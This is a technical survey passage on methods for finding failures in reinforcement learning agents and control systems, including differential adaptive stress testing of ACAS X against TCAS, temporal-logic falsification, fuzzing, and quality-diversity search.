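Different agents seem to share many failures. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) used three standard exercises: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and driving an underpowered car up a hill. For each exercise, it tested three agents trained with different algorithms, with up to 100,000 test cases per agent. The failures formed clusters, which followed similar patterns for all three agents in the same exercise. An old agent and its corrected version are usually more alike than agents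 trained separately, so they probably share even more failures.

Differential adaptive stress testing (DAST) searches directly for scenarios in which one system fails and the other does not. Lee and colleagues run two copies of the simulator, one with the system under test and one with the baseline. For a corrected agent, the baseline is the old agent. At each step, both copies receive the same seed. The pair takes seeds and returns results like a single simulator, so the same tree search works on it.

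Only the reward changes. It has five terms:

- a bonus R_E if the corrected agent fails
- minus its miss distance, d_new, if it doesn't fail
- minus R_E if the old agent fails
- plus its miss distance, d_old, if it doesn't fail
- at each step, the sum of the log-probabilities of the disturbances in the two copies.

The first four terms produce the following rewards at the end of a run.

| Corrected agent | Old agent | Reward at the end |
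|---|---|---|
| fails | succeeds | R_E + d_old |
| fails | fails | 0 |
| succeeds | succeeds | d_old − d_new |
| succeeds | fails | −R_E − d_new |

If the old agent succeeds in a test case, some policy can solve it, so testers can also skip the extra analysis that, according to *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they otherwise need to rule out unsolvable cases. This holds at least while both agents face the same disturbances.

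### ACAS X against its predecessor

Lee and colleagues used DAST to look for cases in which ACAS X led to a near-collision and TCAS, the older system, did not. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters with 3,000 iterations each, or 8.1 million paired runs, and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained near-collisions, and they came from 10 of the encounters. When they reversed the roles to look for cases in which only TCAS failed, they found 39 near-collisions from 22 encounters.

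The number of starts is probably a better measure than the 39% difference in paths that Lee and colleagues emphasise, because paths from the same start are often near-copies of one another. By that measure, TCAS did more than twice as badly. But the numbers are small, and if both systems were equally easy to break, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would still occur about 5% of the time.

Ordinary simulations provide much firmer evidence that ACAS X is safer overall. The same version of ACAS X had a 17% lower risk of near-collision than TCAS in a dataset of 75 million encounters, and a 54% lower risk in a smaller one. In a third dataset, with 6 million encounters, the reduction was 20%. Even so, ACAS X failed in some encounters that TCAS handled safely.

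The new failures resulted partly from the improvement. ACAS X gives its instructions later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary ones, and in one dataset it issued 52% fewer alerts. When aircraft climb or descend very fast, the delay can be too long. In one near-collision, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and the instruction from ACAS X to level off came too late. TCAS resolved the same encounter by warning both aircraft earlier. Lee and colleagues judged all the scenarios operationally rare and left it to the designers to weigh them against the benefits of fewer alerts.

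The TCAS failures had other causes. In one, the two aircraft met almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS gave the pilots instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so obeying brought them closer together. It then reversed its instructions, and the aircraft crossed two more times because the pilots took time to respond. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and did not reverse them.

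Engineers derived the logic of ACAS X in a completely different way from that of TCAS, so ACAS X isn't a corrected version of TCAS. The two differ in far more situations than an agent and its slightly corrected version would. Still, DAST needs only two systems with the same inputs and outputs, which an agent and its corrected version normally have.

### Where the comparison can mislead

As with other paired runs, sharing a seed doesn't guarantee the same disturbances once the two runs diverge. Lee and colleagues intend this so that disturbances can adapt to what each system does. But the old agent may then succeed only because it met easier disturbances, and the search makes this more likely because it favors seeds that are bad for one agent and good for the other. A DAST result is therefore only a candidate break until testers have rerun it with new random numbers.

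The separation also affects the fifth term of the reward. While the two runs match, the sum of the log-probabilities counts every disturbance twice. After they separate, adding the log-probabilities assumes that two disturbances drawn from one seed are independent. The sum is therefore not the log-probability of any single scenario, so "most likely" has a looser meaning in DAST than in AST.

Another problem is that the reward grows with the old agent's miss distance, although a break only requires the old agent to succeed, by any margin. Suppose the bonus is 1,000 and the miss distances are in feet. A break in which the old agent keeps the aircraft 600 feet apart earns 1,600 at the end. If the old agent keeps them 5,000 feet apart and the new one 2,000, neither has failed, but the reward is 3,000. A bonus larger than any possible miss distance would prevent this.

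Even then, the search would prefer breaks in scenarios that were especially easy for the old agent. For the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues detail from the ACAS X search, the log path densities range from about −8 to −43. If distances enter the reward in feet, less than a hundred feet of extra clearance under TCAS would outweigh this whole range. Testers could avoid the bias by capping the old agent's miss distance at a level that already counts as safe. In the doorway, for example, the old robot might get no extra credit for delivering the parcel more than a minute early.

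A small correction also makes the search harder to guide. If the two agents act identically throughout an episode, they have the same outcome and miss distance, so the first four terms of the reward cancel. Only the log-probabilities are left, and these favour ordinary episodes. The reward therefore doesn't guide the search towards states where the agents differ until the search finds one by chance. This was probably a minor problem for ACAS X and TCAS, which differ greatly, but it could be a major one for a robot whose correction affects only closing lifts. A small extra reward for reaching states where the agents act differently might help, although it would also draw the search towards harmless differences.

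DAST also cannot correct a flawed starting state, because the search controls only what happens afterwards. In one of the ACAS X near-collisions, the aircraft began by flying away from each other while turning towards each other. Lee and colleagues could not say how the aircraft would have got into that position or whether it was generally reachable. Testers can reduce this risk by taking starting states from recorded episodes of the corrected agent, or by starting the search early enough that the adversary has to create the unusual position itself.

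### Tests of learned controllers

Researchers have also applied adaptive stress testing to controllers that, unlike ACAS X and TCAS, are neural networks trained by trial and error. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) tested a controller that keeps airliners apart by telling them to speed up, slow down or hold their speed. Each simulated episode had 30 aircraft on two crossing routes. The controller flew most of them, and one, two or five were adversaries that could change only their own speed. The adversaries learned from shared experience, and assigning roles at random kept them from memorising a fixed order of aircraft.

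Guo and colleagues compared these adversaries with aircraft that changed speed at random, running 200 episodes for each setting. The table shows how many aircraft per episode came into conflict with another aircraft.

| Adversarial aircraft | Trained adversaries | Random speed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

Training the adversaries made a large difference with one or two of them and almost none with five. Guo and colleagues also suggest that adversaries can push two of the controller's own aircraft into conflict with each other, but the evidence from this experiment is mixed. With two trained adversaries, such conflicts involved 0.34 aircraft per episode, compared with 0.21 for random speed changes. With five, they involved 0.17, compared with 0.27 for random changes. When some aircraft lost communication, the trained adversaries did better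 in eleven of twelve settings.

Guo and colleagues also removed the adversaries and, keeping the controller unchanged, searched over the lowest and highest speeds that aircraft were allowed to fly. The worst combination they found led to 5.40 aircraft in conflict per episode, compared with 2.60 for the worst found by random trials. Engineers who correct a trained agent by adding a speed limit should therefore test the agent and the limit together.

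Guo and colleagues call their method adaptive stress testing, but its reward contains no disturbance probabilities. An adversary earns reward only for getting close to other aircraft, so the search can return any failure rather than the most likely one. They also did not compare the controller with an earlier version. Both the probabilities and the comparison could be added fairly easily. A model of how real aircraft change speed would supply the log-probabilities, and a second simulator with the earlier controller would turn the test into DAST.

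No published study appears to have used DAST on two versions of one learned agent. The closest method is CoCoMagic, which Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* and developed for driving software that is updated often. Like Lee and colleagues, they object to testing each version separately, because such a search can find severe faults in either version but is not directed towards cases in which the update made the difference.

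CoCoMagic uses an evolutionary algorithm in place of reinforcement learning. It evolves driving scenarios and changes to them, such as adding fog, and runs both versions of the driving system on each combination. A metamorphic rule specifies how behaviour should respond to the change, for example that the car should slow down when visibility drops. CoCoMagic searches for cases where the two versions break the rule to very different degrees. In tests with a neural driving system called Interfuser, it found more distinct and severe differences than simpler search methods.

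DAST needs a probability for each disturbance, which testers may not have for city traffic. CoCoMagic instead keeps scenarios realistic by starting from recorded driving and penalising scenarios that stray too far from it. This is practical, but testers can't use it to determine which of two differences is more likely to occur. A difference in rule-breaking also isn't necessarily a broken state. For example, the updated car may slow down less in fog than the old one and still arrive safely.

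The ship tests by Sitorus and colleagues suggest that testers could reuse a trained adversary when an agent changes. Their modular simulator lets them swap one version of the collision-avoidance system for another and keep the adversary, which they report "can be made effective" against the other version. Testers of a corrected agent could therefore train an adversary once on the old agent and adapt it after each correction. But the adversary would still search only one system at a time, so testers would have to replay each failure it finds with the old agent to see whether the failure is new.

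## Falsification guided by a measure of how close a run came to failure

In adaptive stress testing, the adversary's reward combines a miss distance with the probability of the disturbances, and testers usually define the distance by hand. Falsification tools mostly ignore probability and compute the distance automatically from a written requirement. This distance, called the robustness value, is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if the run violated it, and its size is the margin. A search that keeps lowering this value should move from runs that meet the requirement easily to near misses and then to a violation.

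### Turning a requirement into a number

Engineers usually write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for describing how quantities such as distance or speed may change over time. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed graded values of this kind for metric temporal logic, a closely related language.

The smallest part of an STL formula is an inequality. If d is the delivery robot's distance in metres from the nearest person, "at least 2 metres away" becomes d − 2 ≥ 0, and d − 2 is the robustness value at that moment. Larger formulas follow a few rules, which Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give in full:

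- **not A:** reverse the sign of A's value.
- **A and B:** take the smaller of the two values.
- **A or B:** take the larger.
- **always A:** take the lowest value of A in the time window.
- **eventually A:** take the highest value of A in the time window.
- **A until B:** for each moment in the window, take the smaller of B's value then and A's lowest value so far. The highest of these results is the robustness value.

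The table shows eight seconds of a made-up delivery, in metres.

| Time in seconds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest person (d) | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| d − 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Distance to recipient's desk (g) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 − g | −11 | −8 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

For "always keep at least 2 metres away", the robustness value is the lowest number in the second row, 0.4, so the robot met the requirement with 40 centimetres to spare. If the person had been 1.7 metres away at the closest point, the value would have been −0.3. For "within 8 seconds, eventually come within 1 metre of the desk", the value is the highest number in the last row, −5, because the robot stopped 5 metres too far away. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives the smaller of the two values, −5.

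Corso and colleagues point out that one run can disprove a claim that something bad never happens, but disproving a claim that something good will eventually happen takes a formal argument. For example, a robot that has stood in a doorway for an hour might still deliver its parcel later. A test can refute the second kind of claim only if the claim includes a time limit.

### The search loop

To search over scenarios, a tool first has to describe them with a fixed set of numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Seven numbers set the throttle at evenly spaced times, three set the brake, and the tool draws smooth curves between them. The search then repeats four steps:

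1. Choose values for the ten numbers.
2. Simulate the drive.
3. Compute the robustness value, which here is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.
4. Stop if it is negative. Otherwise, use the scores so far to choose again.

Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in that period and a robustness value of about 0.4. Full throttle at all seven points raises the top speed to 120.2 and lowers the robustness value to about −0.2, which is a violation. Such violations are hard to find by chance. In the 2026 falsification competition, random sampling found no violations of this requirement in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each.

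### Choosing the next scenario

Because the rules take the lowest or highest of several values, the robustness value can change abruptly from one scenario to the next. It can also have many local minima, scenarios that score lower than all their neighbours without violating anything. Optimisers for falsification therefore need a way to leave a local minimum.

**Simulated annealing** makes a random change to the current scenario and keeps it if the score falls. If the score rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−βΔ). With β = 5, it accepts a rise of 0.2 about 37% of the time and a rise of 1 less than 1% of the time. Raising β during the search lowers these probabilities.

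**The cross-entropy method** draws a batch of scenarios from a probability distribution, keeps those with the lowest scores, and fits the distribution to them before drawing the next batch. According to Corso and colleagues, testers often keep between 1% and 20% of each batch. If the distribution is a single bell curve, it may end up producing only one kind of failure.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried scenarios and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then simulates a scenario whose predicted score is low or very uncertain. Fitting the model takes extra computation, which is worthwhile when each simulation is slow. The model can also allow for random variation in the scores.

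**Tree methods** reuse the beginnings of earlier runs. A rapidly-exploring random tree picks a random target state, finds the nearest state it has already reached, and tries a disturbance that leads from there towards the target. This requires a simulator that can return to earlier states and a measure of distance between states. Lee and colleagues note that the right measure is unclear when a state mixes many quantities of different kinds.

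Reinforcement learning trains an adversary, as in adaptive stress testing (AST). Corso and colleagues consider this approach well suited to random environments and long episodes, but warn that it can need many simulations and that training can be brittle.

The table compares results that Khandait and colleagues report for two requirements on the simulated car. Each tool had ten runs per requirement, and the averages include only successful runs.

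| Method (tool) | Speed limit: successful runs | Average simulations | Engine-speed limit: successful runs | Average simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | – | 10 | 18.8 |
| Simulated annealing (ATheNA) | 0 | – | 10 | 83.4 |
| Bayesian optimisation (Ψ-TaLiRo) | 5 | 1,131.7 | 10 | 13.7 |
| Tree search (ForeSee) | 8 | 472.6 | 7 | 52.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | 10 | 30.7 | 10 | 20.7 |
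| Large language model (GLLMPro) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The methods' results differ greatly on the speed limit, but random sampling beat several of them on the easier requirement. The comparison is rough, because the teams configured their own tools and Ψ-TaLiRo had to split 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the car. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner. CRLFal may have succeeded partly because its reward reflects, at each step, how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation, so the adversary doesn't have to wait for the final score.

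The language model's results are less surprising given that its input includes names such as "throttle" and "speed", from which it can infer that full throttle will break a speed limit. A numerical optimiser receives only ten unnamed numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool with GPT-5 mini. For 6 of 21 requirements, the tool's first simulation found a violation in all ten runs. But with a neural network that controls a levitating magnet, it succeeded in only one of ten runs, while random sampling always succeeded and took 38.6 simulations on average. The benchmarks are also public, so the model's training data may have included discussions of them. Testers of a corrected agent could describe the correction in the prompt. From that description, a model might well predict that a robot retrained to slow down near people could get stuck behind one.

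### The worst failure or the likeliest

According to Lee and colleagues, falsification searches for the failure with the lowest robustness value, whereas AST searches for the most likely one. In the delivery robot's building, falsification would therefore favour a failure involving crowds at every lift over one involving a single person in a doorway. But many falsification tools stop at the first negative value, so they may return either failure.

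Falsification has the advantage that it needs no disturbance model. Testers who do have one can combine the two aims with a cost function that Corso and colleagues describe:

cost(x) = ρ(x) if ρ(x) ≥ 0, and −p(x) if ρ(x) < 0

Here, ρ(x) is the robustness value of scenario x and p(x) is its probability. The search first reduces the robustness value until it finds a failure. After that, it can reduce the cost further only by finding a more probable failure.

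### Falsification of driving systems

S-TaLiRo and Breach are toolboxes that combine simulation, robustness values and optimisers. Engineers often use them to test Simulink models, which use connected blocks to describe components such as a car's transmission. Five of the eight entrants in the 2026 competition used S-TaLiRo, its Python version Ψ-TaLiRo, or Breach.

Testing a whole autonomous vehicle also requires a way to describe traffic. Scenic is a programming language in which testers specify a range of scenarios, including where another car might start and how hard it might brake. VerifAI chooses specific values from that range and searches for violations. *D4+* (2025) used Scenic and VerifAI with the driving simulator CARLA to find attacks by an adversarial car, and compared Bayesian optimisation with the cross-entropy method. Corso and colleagues list lane following, intersections,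 lane changes and columns of vehicles as common test situations. Collisions are the usual failure condition, but some studies also count violations of traffic law.

*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) describes an adversary trained against cars with adaptive cruise control and automatic lane changing. The adversary drives ahead of the other cars and succeeds if two of them come too close to each other while it stays safe. Requiring the adversary to stay safe rules out attacks in which it crashes into another car.

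The adversary learns with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that suits continuous actions such as steering. It receives 346 numbers from simulated laser scanners and controls its own acceleration and steering. At each step, it earns reward for speed and forward progress. The robustness value affects the reward only at the end of a run, when the adversary receives a reward for success or one for failure depending on the value's sign. A near miss earns no more at that point than a harmless drive, so the study doesn't test whether the size of the robustness value helps reinforcement learning.

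Chang and colleagues compared this adversary with the cross-entropy method, their only baseline, in a single-lane column of cars and on a multi-lane highway. The table gives averages over four repetitions with 1,000 samples each.

| | Column: cross-entropy | Column: soft actor-critic | Highway: cross-entropy | Highway: soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 527.75 | 103.75 | 117.75 | 154.75 |
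| Seconds per simulation | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Discrepancy (lower is more varied) | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| Dispersion (lower is more varied) | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.830 |
| Risk score (higher is more severe) | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.233 | 0.402 |

Soft actor-critic found more counterexamples on the highway than the cross-entropy method, but its simulations took over three times as long. It averaged about 47 seconds per counterexample, compared with 19 for the cross-entropy method. In the column, it took about ten times as long per counterexample as the cross-entropy method.

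Discrepancy measures how unevenly the counterexamples are spread, and dispersion measures the gaps between them. By both measures, soft actor-critic found slightly more varied failures in the column. On the highway, it did worse on discrepancy and barely better on dispersion. Chang and colleagues also say soft actor-critic's counterexamples are more realistic, because the adversary's driving was closer to that of an ordinary car. However, these differences were smaller than the variation between repetitions.

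Its clearest advantage is that it produces more severe crashes on the highway, where the adversary can steer as well as brake. It also isn't limited to a scripted manoeuvre, whereas the cross-entropy method only adjusts the settings of one. This could matter for a corrected agent if nobody can guess which manoeuvre now makes it fail.

### An objective for a corrected agent

None of these searches looks for failures that are new since a correction. The following objective would, but it is a construction rather than an established method:

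minimise ρ_new(x) subject to ρ_old(x) > 0

Paired runs of the corrected and the old agent in scenario x give the robustness values ρ_new(x) and ρ_old(x). A negative ρ_new(x) that satisfies the condition is a candidate break. For example, the delivery robot's robustness value could be the number of minutes left before its deadline.

| Scenario | ρ_old | ρ_new | ρ_new − ρ_old | max(−ρ_old, ρ_new) |
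|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd in the corridor | −5 | −6 | −1 | 5 |
| Person in the doorway | 2 | −3 | −5 | −2 |
| Long detour | 7 | 1 | −6 | 1 |

Searching only for the lowest ρ_new would return the crowd scenario, in which the old robot was also late. Minimising the difference would return the detour, in which both robots arrive on time. Minimising ρ_new under the condition excludes the crowd and returns the doorway, which has a lower ρ_new than the detour.

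Many tools can't handle such a condition directly, but testers can use the value in the last column instead. This is the robustness value of the requirement "if the old agent succeeds, the corrected agent succeeds", since "if A then B" means the same as "not A or B", and it is negative only for breaks. Testers can therefore run both simulators as a single system, as in differential adaptive stress testing, and give this requirement to an ordinary falsification tool.

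The formula also guides the search when the two agents behave identically. ρ_old and ρ_new are then equal, and the value is their distance from zero. The search therefore moves towards scenarios in which both agents only just succeed or only just fail, where a small difference in behaviour is most likely to change the result. However, it may miss breaks in easy deliveries. If the old robot usually gets through the doorway with several minutes to spare, the formula does not direct the search there until a run has shown the corrected robot falling behind.

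Corso and colleagues describe a related method for cars with a learned perception component. The method runs falsification once with a perfect version of the component and once with the worst possible version. The search then concentrates on scenarios in which the car is safe with the perfect version and fails with the worst one, because the component's mistakes can change the outcome only in those scenarios.

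### Where the search stalls

The robustness value often depends on a single moment, so large changes elsewhere in a run may leave it unchanged. For example, a robot may be required to reach a speed of at least 0.1 metres per second at some point in every 30-second window. If it normally drives at 0.8, a stop of 5 seconds and one of 25 seconds can both score 0.7, while a stop of 30 seconds scores −0.1. The search therefore cannot use the score to tell that longer stops bring the run closer to a violation. A 30-second limit on the waiting time is nearly the same requirement, but its score falls with every second of waiting.

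Requirements joined by "and" cause problems when their parts use different units. Suppose the robot must keep 2 metres away from people and also deliver within 600 seconds. If it has 0.4 metres and 240 seconds to spare, the score is the smaller number, 0.4. The score stays at 0.4 even if a person in a doorway reduces the spare time to 30 seconds, so it doesn't guide the search towards a late delivery.

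The same happens in requirements that contain an "if". One competition requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 50 for the first 8 seconds. If the engine reaches 3,400 and the car reaches 55, the score is the larger of 400 and −5. The car's speed has no effect on the score until the engine speed falls almost to 3,000. Random sampling found violations of this requirement in all ten runs. Bayesian optimisation found them in only six, although its shared budget may be part of the reason. ForeSee, which scores one part of a requirement at a time and treats the others as true or false, succeeded in all ten runs with about half as many simulations as random sampling.

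Testers can also rescale the parts to a common range if they know how far each quantity can vary. When "and" joins the parts, running a separate search for each is simpler, since violating any one violates the whole requirement. Requirements with "if" need another check, because a run meets them automatically when the condition never arises. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) therefore measures how well ships follow the rules in "nonvacuous" encounters, those in which a rule applies.

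Some failures have no degrees. A parcel is delivered to either the right desk or the wrong one, so until the search finds a wrong delivery, every scenario gets the same score and the optimiser does no better than random sampling. Testers can look for a related quantity that varies, such as the robot's confidence score when it read the label.

Changing how scenarios are described can also help. Another competition requirement is that a car that shifts into first gear must stay there for 2.5 seconds. When the pedals could change only in steps at fixed times, random sampling found a violation in all ten runs, after about 20 simulations on average. When the pedal signals could vary more freely, it succeeded in only one run of ten. This difference suggests that testers should try several descriptions before switching to a more elaborate optimiser.

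A better optimiser cannot find violations of a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the requirements for the robot cover only distance and delivery time, a corrected robot that blocks a lift door for half a minute on every trip may satisfy them all. Engineers can use the old agent's logs to look for missing requirements. If the old robot never blocked a lift door for more than 5 seconds in 100,000 deliveries, they can make that limit a requirement and try to falsify it with the corrected robot. Some violations will be harmless or even intended, so someone still has to judge them.

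## Searching over environments and opponents for varied failures

Adaptive stress testing and other optimisers tend to return near-copies of a failure they have already found, because the agent usually does badly in similar scenarios too. A single update can change a network's behaviour in many unrelated states, so testers of a corrected agent should expect more than one kind of failure. They need a search that returns different failures, and they have to decide what counts as different.

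A single update can change a network's behaviour in many unrelated states, so testers of a corrected agent should expect several kinds of failure. They need a search that finds different kinds, and they have to decide what counts as different.

### Fuzzing starting states

Fuzzing is a software-testing technique in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. For an agent, the input is usually the starting state, and the tool doesn't interfere after that. One of the best-known fuzzers for agents comes from Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*. It works in five steps:

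1. Draw random starting states, run the agent from each, and store them in a pool with the reward that the agent earned.
2. Shift each state slightly, run the agent again, and record how much the reward changed. This change is the state's sensitivity.
3. Pick a state from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, and alter it at random.
4. Run the agent from the altered state and save the state if the agent fails.
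5. If the agent succeeds, add the altered state to the pool if the reward was lower than before or the run passed through unfamiliar states. Then return to step 3.

Suppose the delivery robot usually arrives with four minutes to spare, but moving one person half a metre towards a doorway delays it by three minutes. That starting state has high sensitivity, so the fuzzer will pick it often and will probably soon place the person in the doorway.

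MDPFuzz detects unfamiliar runs by fitting two statistical models to the states it has seen so far. Pang and colleagues reported that this helped find more failures, but Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original program. In one task, for example, the pool stored the final states of runs instead of the starting states. The simpler fuzzer meant for comparison existed for only one of the four tasks, and there it was slowed down by computing familiarity scores it didn't use. After Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed these problems, the simpler fuzzer found more failures than MDPFuzz in three of the four tasks.

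They also rewrote both fuzzers from scratch and ran 5,000 tests on each of seven agents, including an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a two-legged walker and a simulated car. The simpler fuzzer always found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz. It found 175% more in the aircraft system and 33% more in the car. Computing familiarity more than doubled the total running time for every agent except the car.

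Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven agents. The exception was a lunar lander that failed from only about 0.5% of starting states. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested it from 4 million evenly spaced starts and found the failures concentrated in certain regions, which should have favoured the fuzzers. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* suggests a possible reason. In its version of the task, some successful landings also earned low rewards, and these lay far from the failures, so following low rewards can lead a search away from the failures.

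### Recombining recorded episodes

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a tool that looks for functional faults, which are episodes that contain an unsafe state regardless of the reward. It doesn't rely on reward alone because a car that ignores stop signs may arrive earlier and earn more reward.

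STARLA runs a genetic algorithm on whole episodes. It starts with recorded episodes, for instance from the agent's training, and recombines and alters them to produce new candidates. A learned classifier predicts which candidates contain a fault, and the search favours those. A candidate is useful only if the agent would take the actions in it, so testers have to check that it is consistent with the policy.

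The classifier would have little to learn from if every state were unique, so STARLA groups similar states. The tested agents estimate a value Q(s, a), the future reward they expect after taking action a in state s. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and d sets how coarse the groups are. With d = 1, a state with values of 3.2 for left and 7.9 for right falls into the same group as one with 3.6 and 7.4, because both round up to 4 and 8. States are therefore grouped by how the agent rates its options rather than by how they look.

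Zolfagharian and colleagues tested two agents, one that balances a pole on a cart and one that drives an underpowered car up a hill. STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing with the same number of episodes. After a correction, testers would have to redo much of the preparation because retraining changes the Q values, which changes the groups. Episodes recorded with the old agent are also valid only up to the first state in which the corrected agent acts differently.

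### Starting close to danger

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues) builds tests without using the agent. It first solves the task with a depth-first search, which follows one sequence of actions as far as it can and backs up whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The search produces a path from start to goal. Some states on the path, called boundary states, have a neighbour from which the search had to back up, so a wrong action in a boundary state can lead to an unsafe state.

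If actions have random results, the search has to try each action several times. To be 90% sure of seeing a result that follows an action 10% of the time, it needs 22 tries, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1.

Each test replays the path's actions up to a boundary state, hands control to the agent for a fixed number of steps, and records whether the agent reaches an unsafe state. Other tests hand over control slightly earlier or later. A further set replaces the last k actions before the boundary state with every possible combination. With five available actions and k = 2, this gives 25 tests per boundary state. Tappler and colleagues applied the method to agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros.

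This suits corrected agents because the old and corrected agents can take the same tests. Testers can compare their failure rates at each boundary state, but they still have to check whether the corrected agent would ever reach that state on its own.

The method would probably miss the doorway, though. Standing still isn't unsafe, so the search wouldn't back up from it unless the state included the time left, and Tappler and colleagues suggest leaving time out to speed up the search. But their framework also has a performance test that might catch a stuck robot. The test alters the original path to produce many varied ones, favouring those that earn high rewards and visit new states. It then starts the agent at points along these paths and compares its average reward with the reward from continuing the recorded actions, which would be higher than that of a robot that waits forever.

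### Keeping one failure per kind of behaviour

All of these searches can return mostly one common failure and miss others. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should look for varied failures rather than as many as possible, because many similar car crashes reveal little about the agent. They use quality diversity, a family of evolutionary algorithms that keep the best solution found for each kind of behaviour. Here, the best solution is the starting state from which the agent receives the least reward.

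MAP-Elites, a widely used algorithm of this family, uses a grid to define the kinds of behaviour. For the delivery robot, the rows could be the place where it stopped longest and the columns the length of that stop. Each cell in this made-up example holds the worst delivery of that kind found so far, measured by the minutes left before the deadline.

| Place of longest stop | Under 1 minute | 1 to 5 minutes | Over 5 minutes |
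|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6 | 3 | empty |
| Doorway | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| Lift | 6 | 2 | empty |

The algorithm picks scenarios from the grid, alters them and runs the agent. Suppose that in one new run the robot waits six minutes at a lift and arrives a minute late. An optimiser that looks only for the lowest value would not pursue this run, because −1 is a less severe failure than −3. MAP-Elites stores the run because its cell is empty, and later searches for worse cases near it. If another doorway run is two minutes late, the algorithm discards it because the doorway cell already contains a worse one.

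Testers could look for breaks by storing the combined value from falsification, max(−ρ_old, ρ_new). This value is negative only if the old agent succeeds and the corrected agent fails. The grid would then hold the clearest break for each kind of behaviour.

Mazouni and colleagues compared two quality-diversity algorithms with an existing testing method on three tasks and found that the algorithms exposed more diverse failures without needing more tests. Their experiments had no randomness during an episode. *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, a follow-up by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, adds random environments. It reports better diversity without a significant loss in the number of faults, and it introduces a general description of behaviour that needs no knowledge of the task. Such a description helps because a poorly chosen grid hides failures. If the robot's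 grid recorded only the length of the stop, the doorway and lift failures would share a cell, and only the more severe one would be kept.

### Where random testing does as well

Most of these methods have favourable results from their own inventors. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, July 2026) independently compares five of them with random testing, running each for 12 hours per task with five repeats. The tasks were MountainCar, the hill-climbing exercise STARLA also used; BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground; and city driving in the CARLA simulator. From random starts, the agents failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of the time, respectively.

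Of the three methods not yet described, CureFuzz favours scenarios that a neural network identifies as novel, G-Model uses a diffusion model to generate unusual starts, and SeqDivFuzz stops a test early if it resembles previous ones. Kang and colleagues used the version of MDPFuzz that followed from the replication.

They counted a crash only if a second, independently trained agent completed the same test. The table shows the average number of crashes and, for two of the tasks, the number of clusters a program found when it grouped the crashed runs by behaviour.

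| Method | MountainCar: crashes | BipedalWalker: crashes | BipedalWalker: clusters | CARLA: crashes | CARLA: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| Quality diversity | 5,455 | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

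Random testing found almost as many crashes as MDPFuzz on MountainCar and came second on BipedalWalker, largely because it spends no time choosing tests. On CARLA, MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many crashes as random testing, but its crashes formed only two clusters, compared with about six for random testing. The CARLA figures are rough because the number of crashes that MDPFuzz and quality diversity found varied by more than half between repeats.

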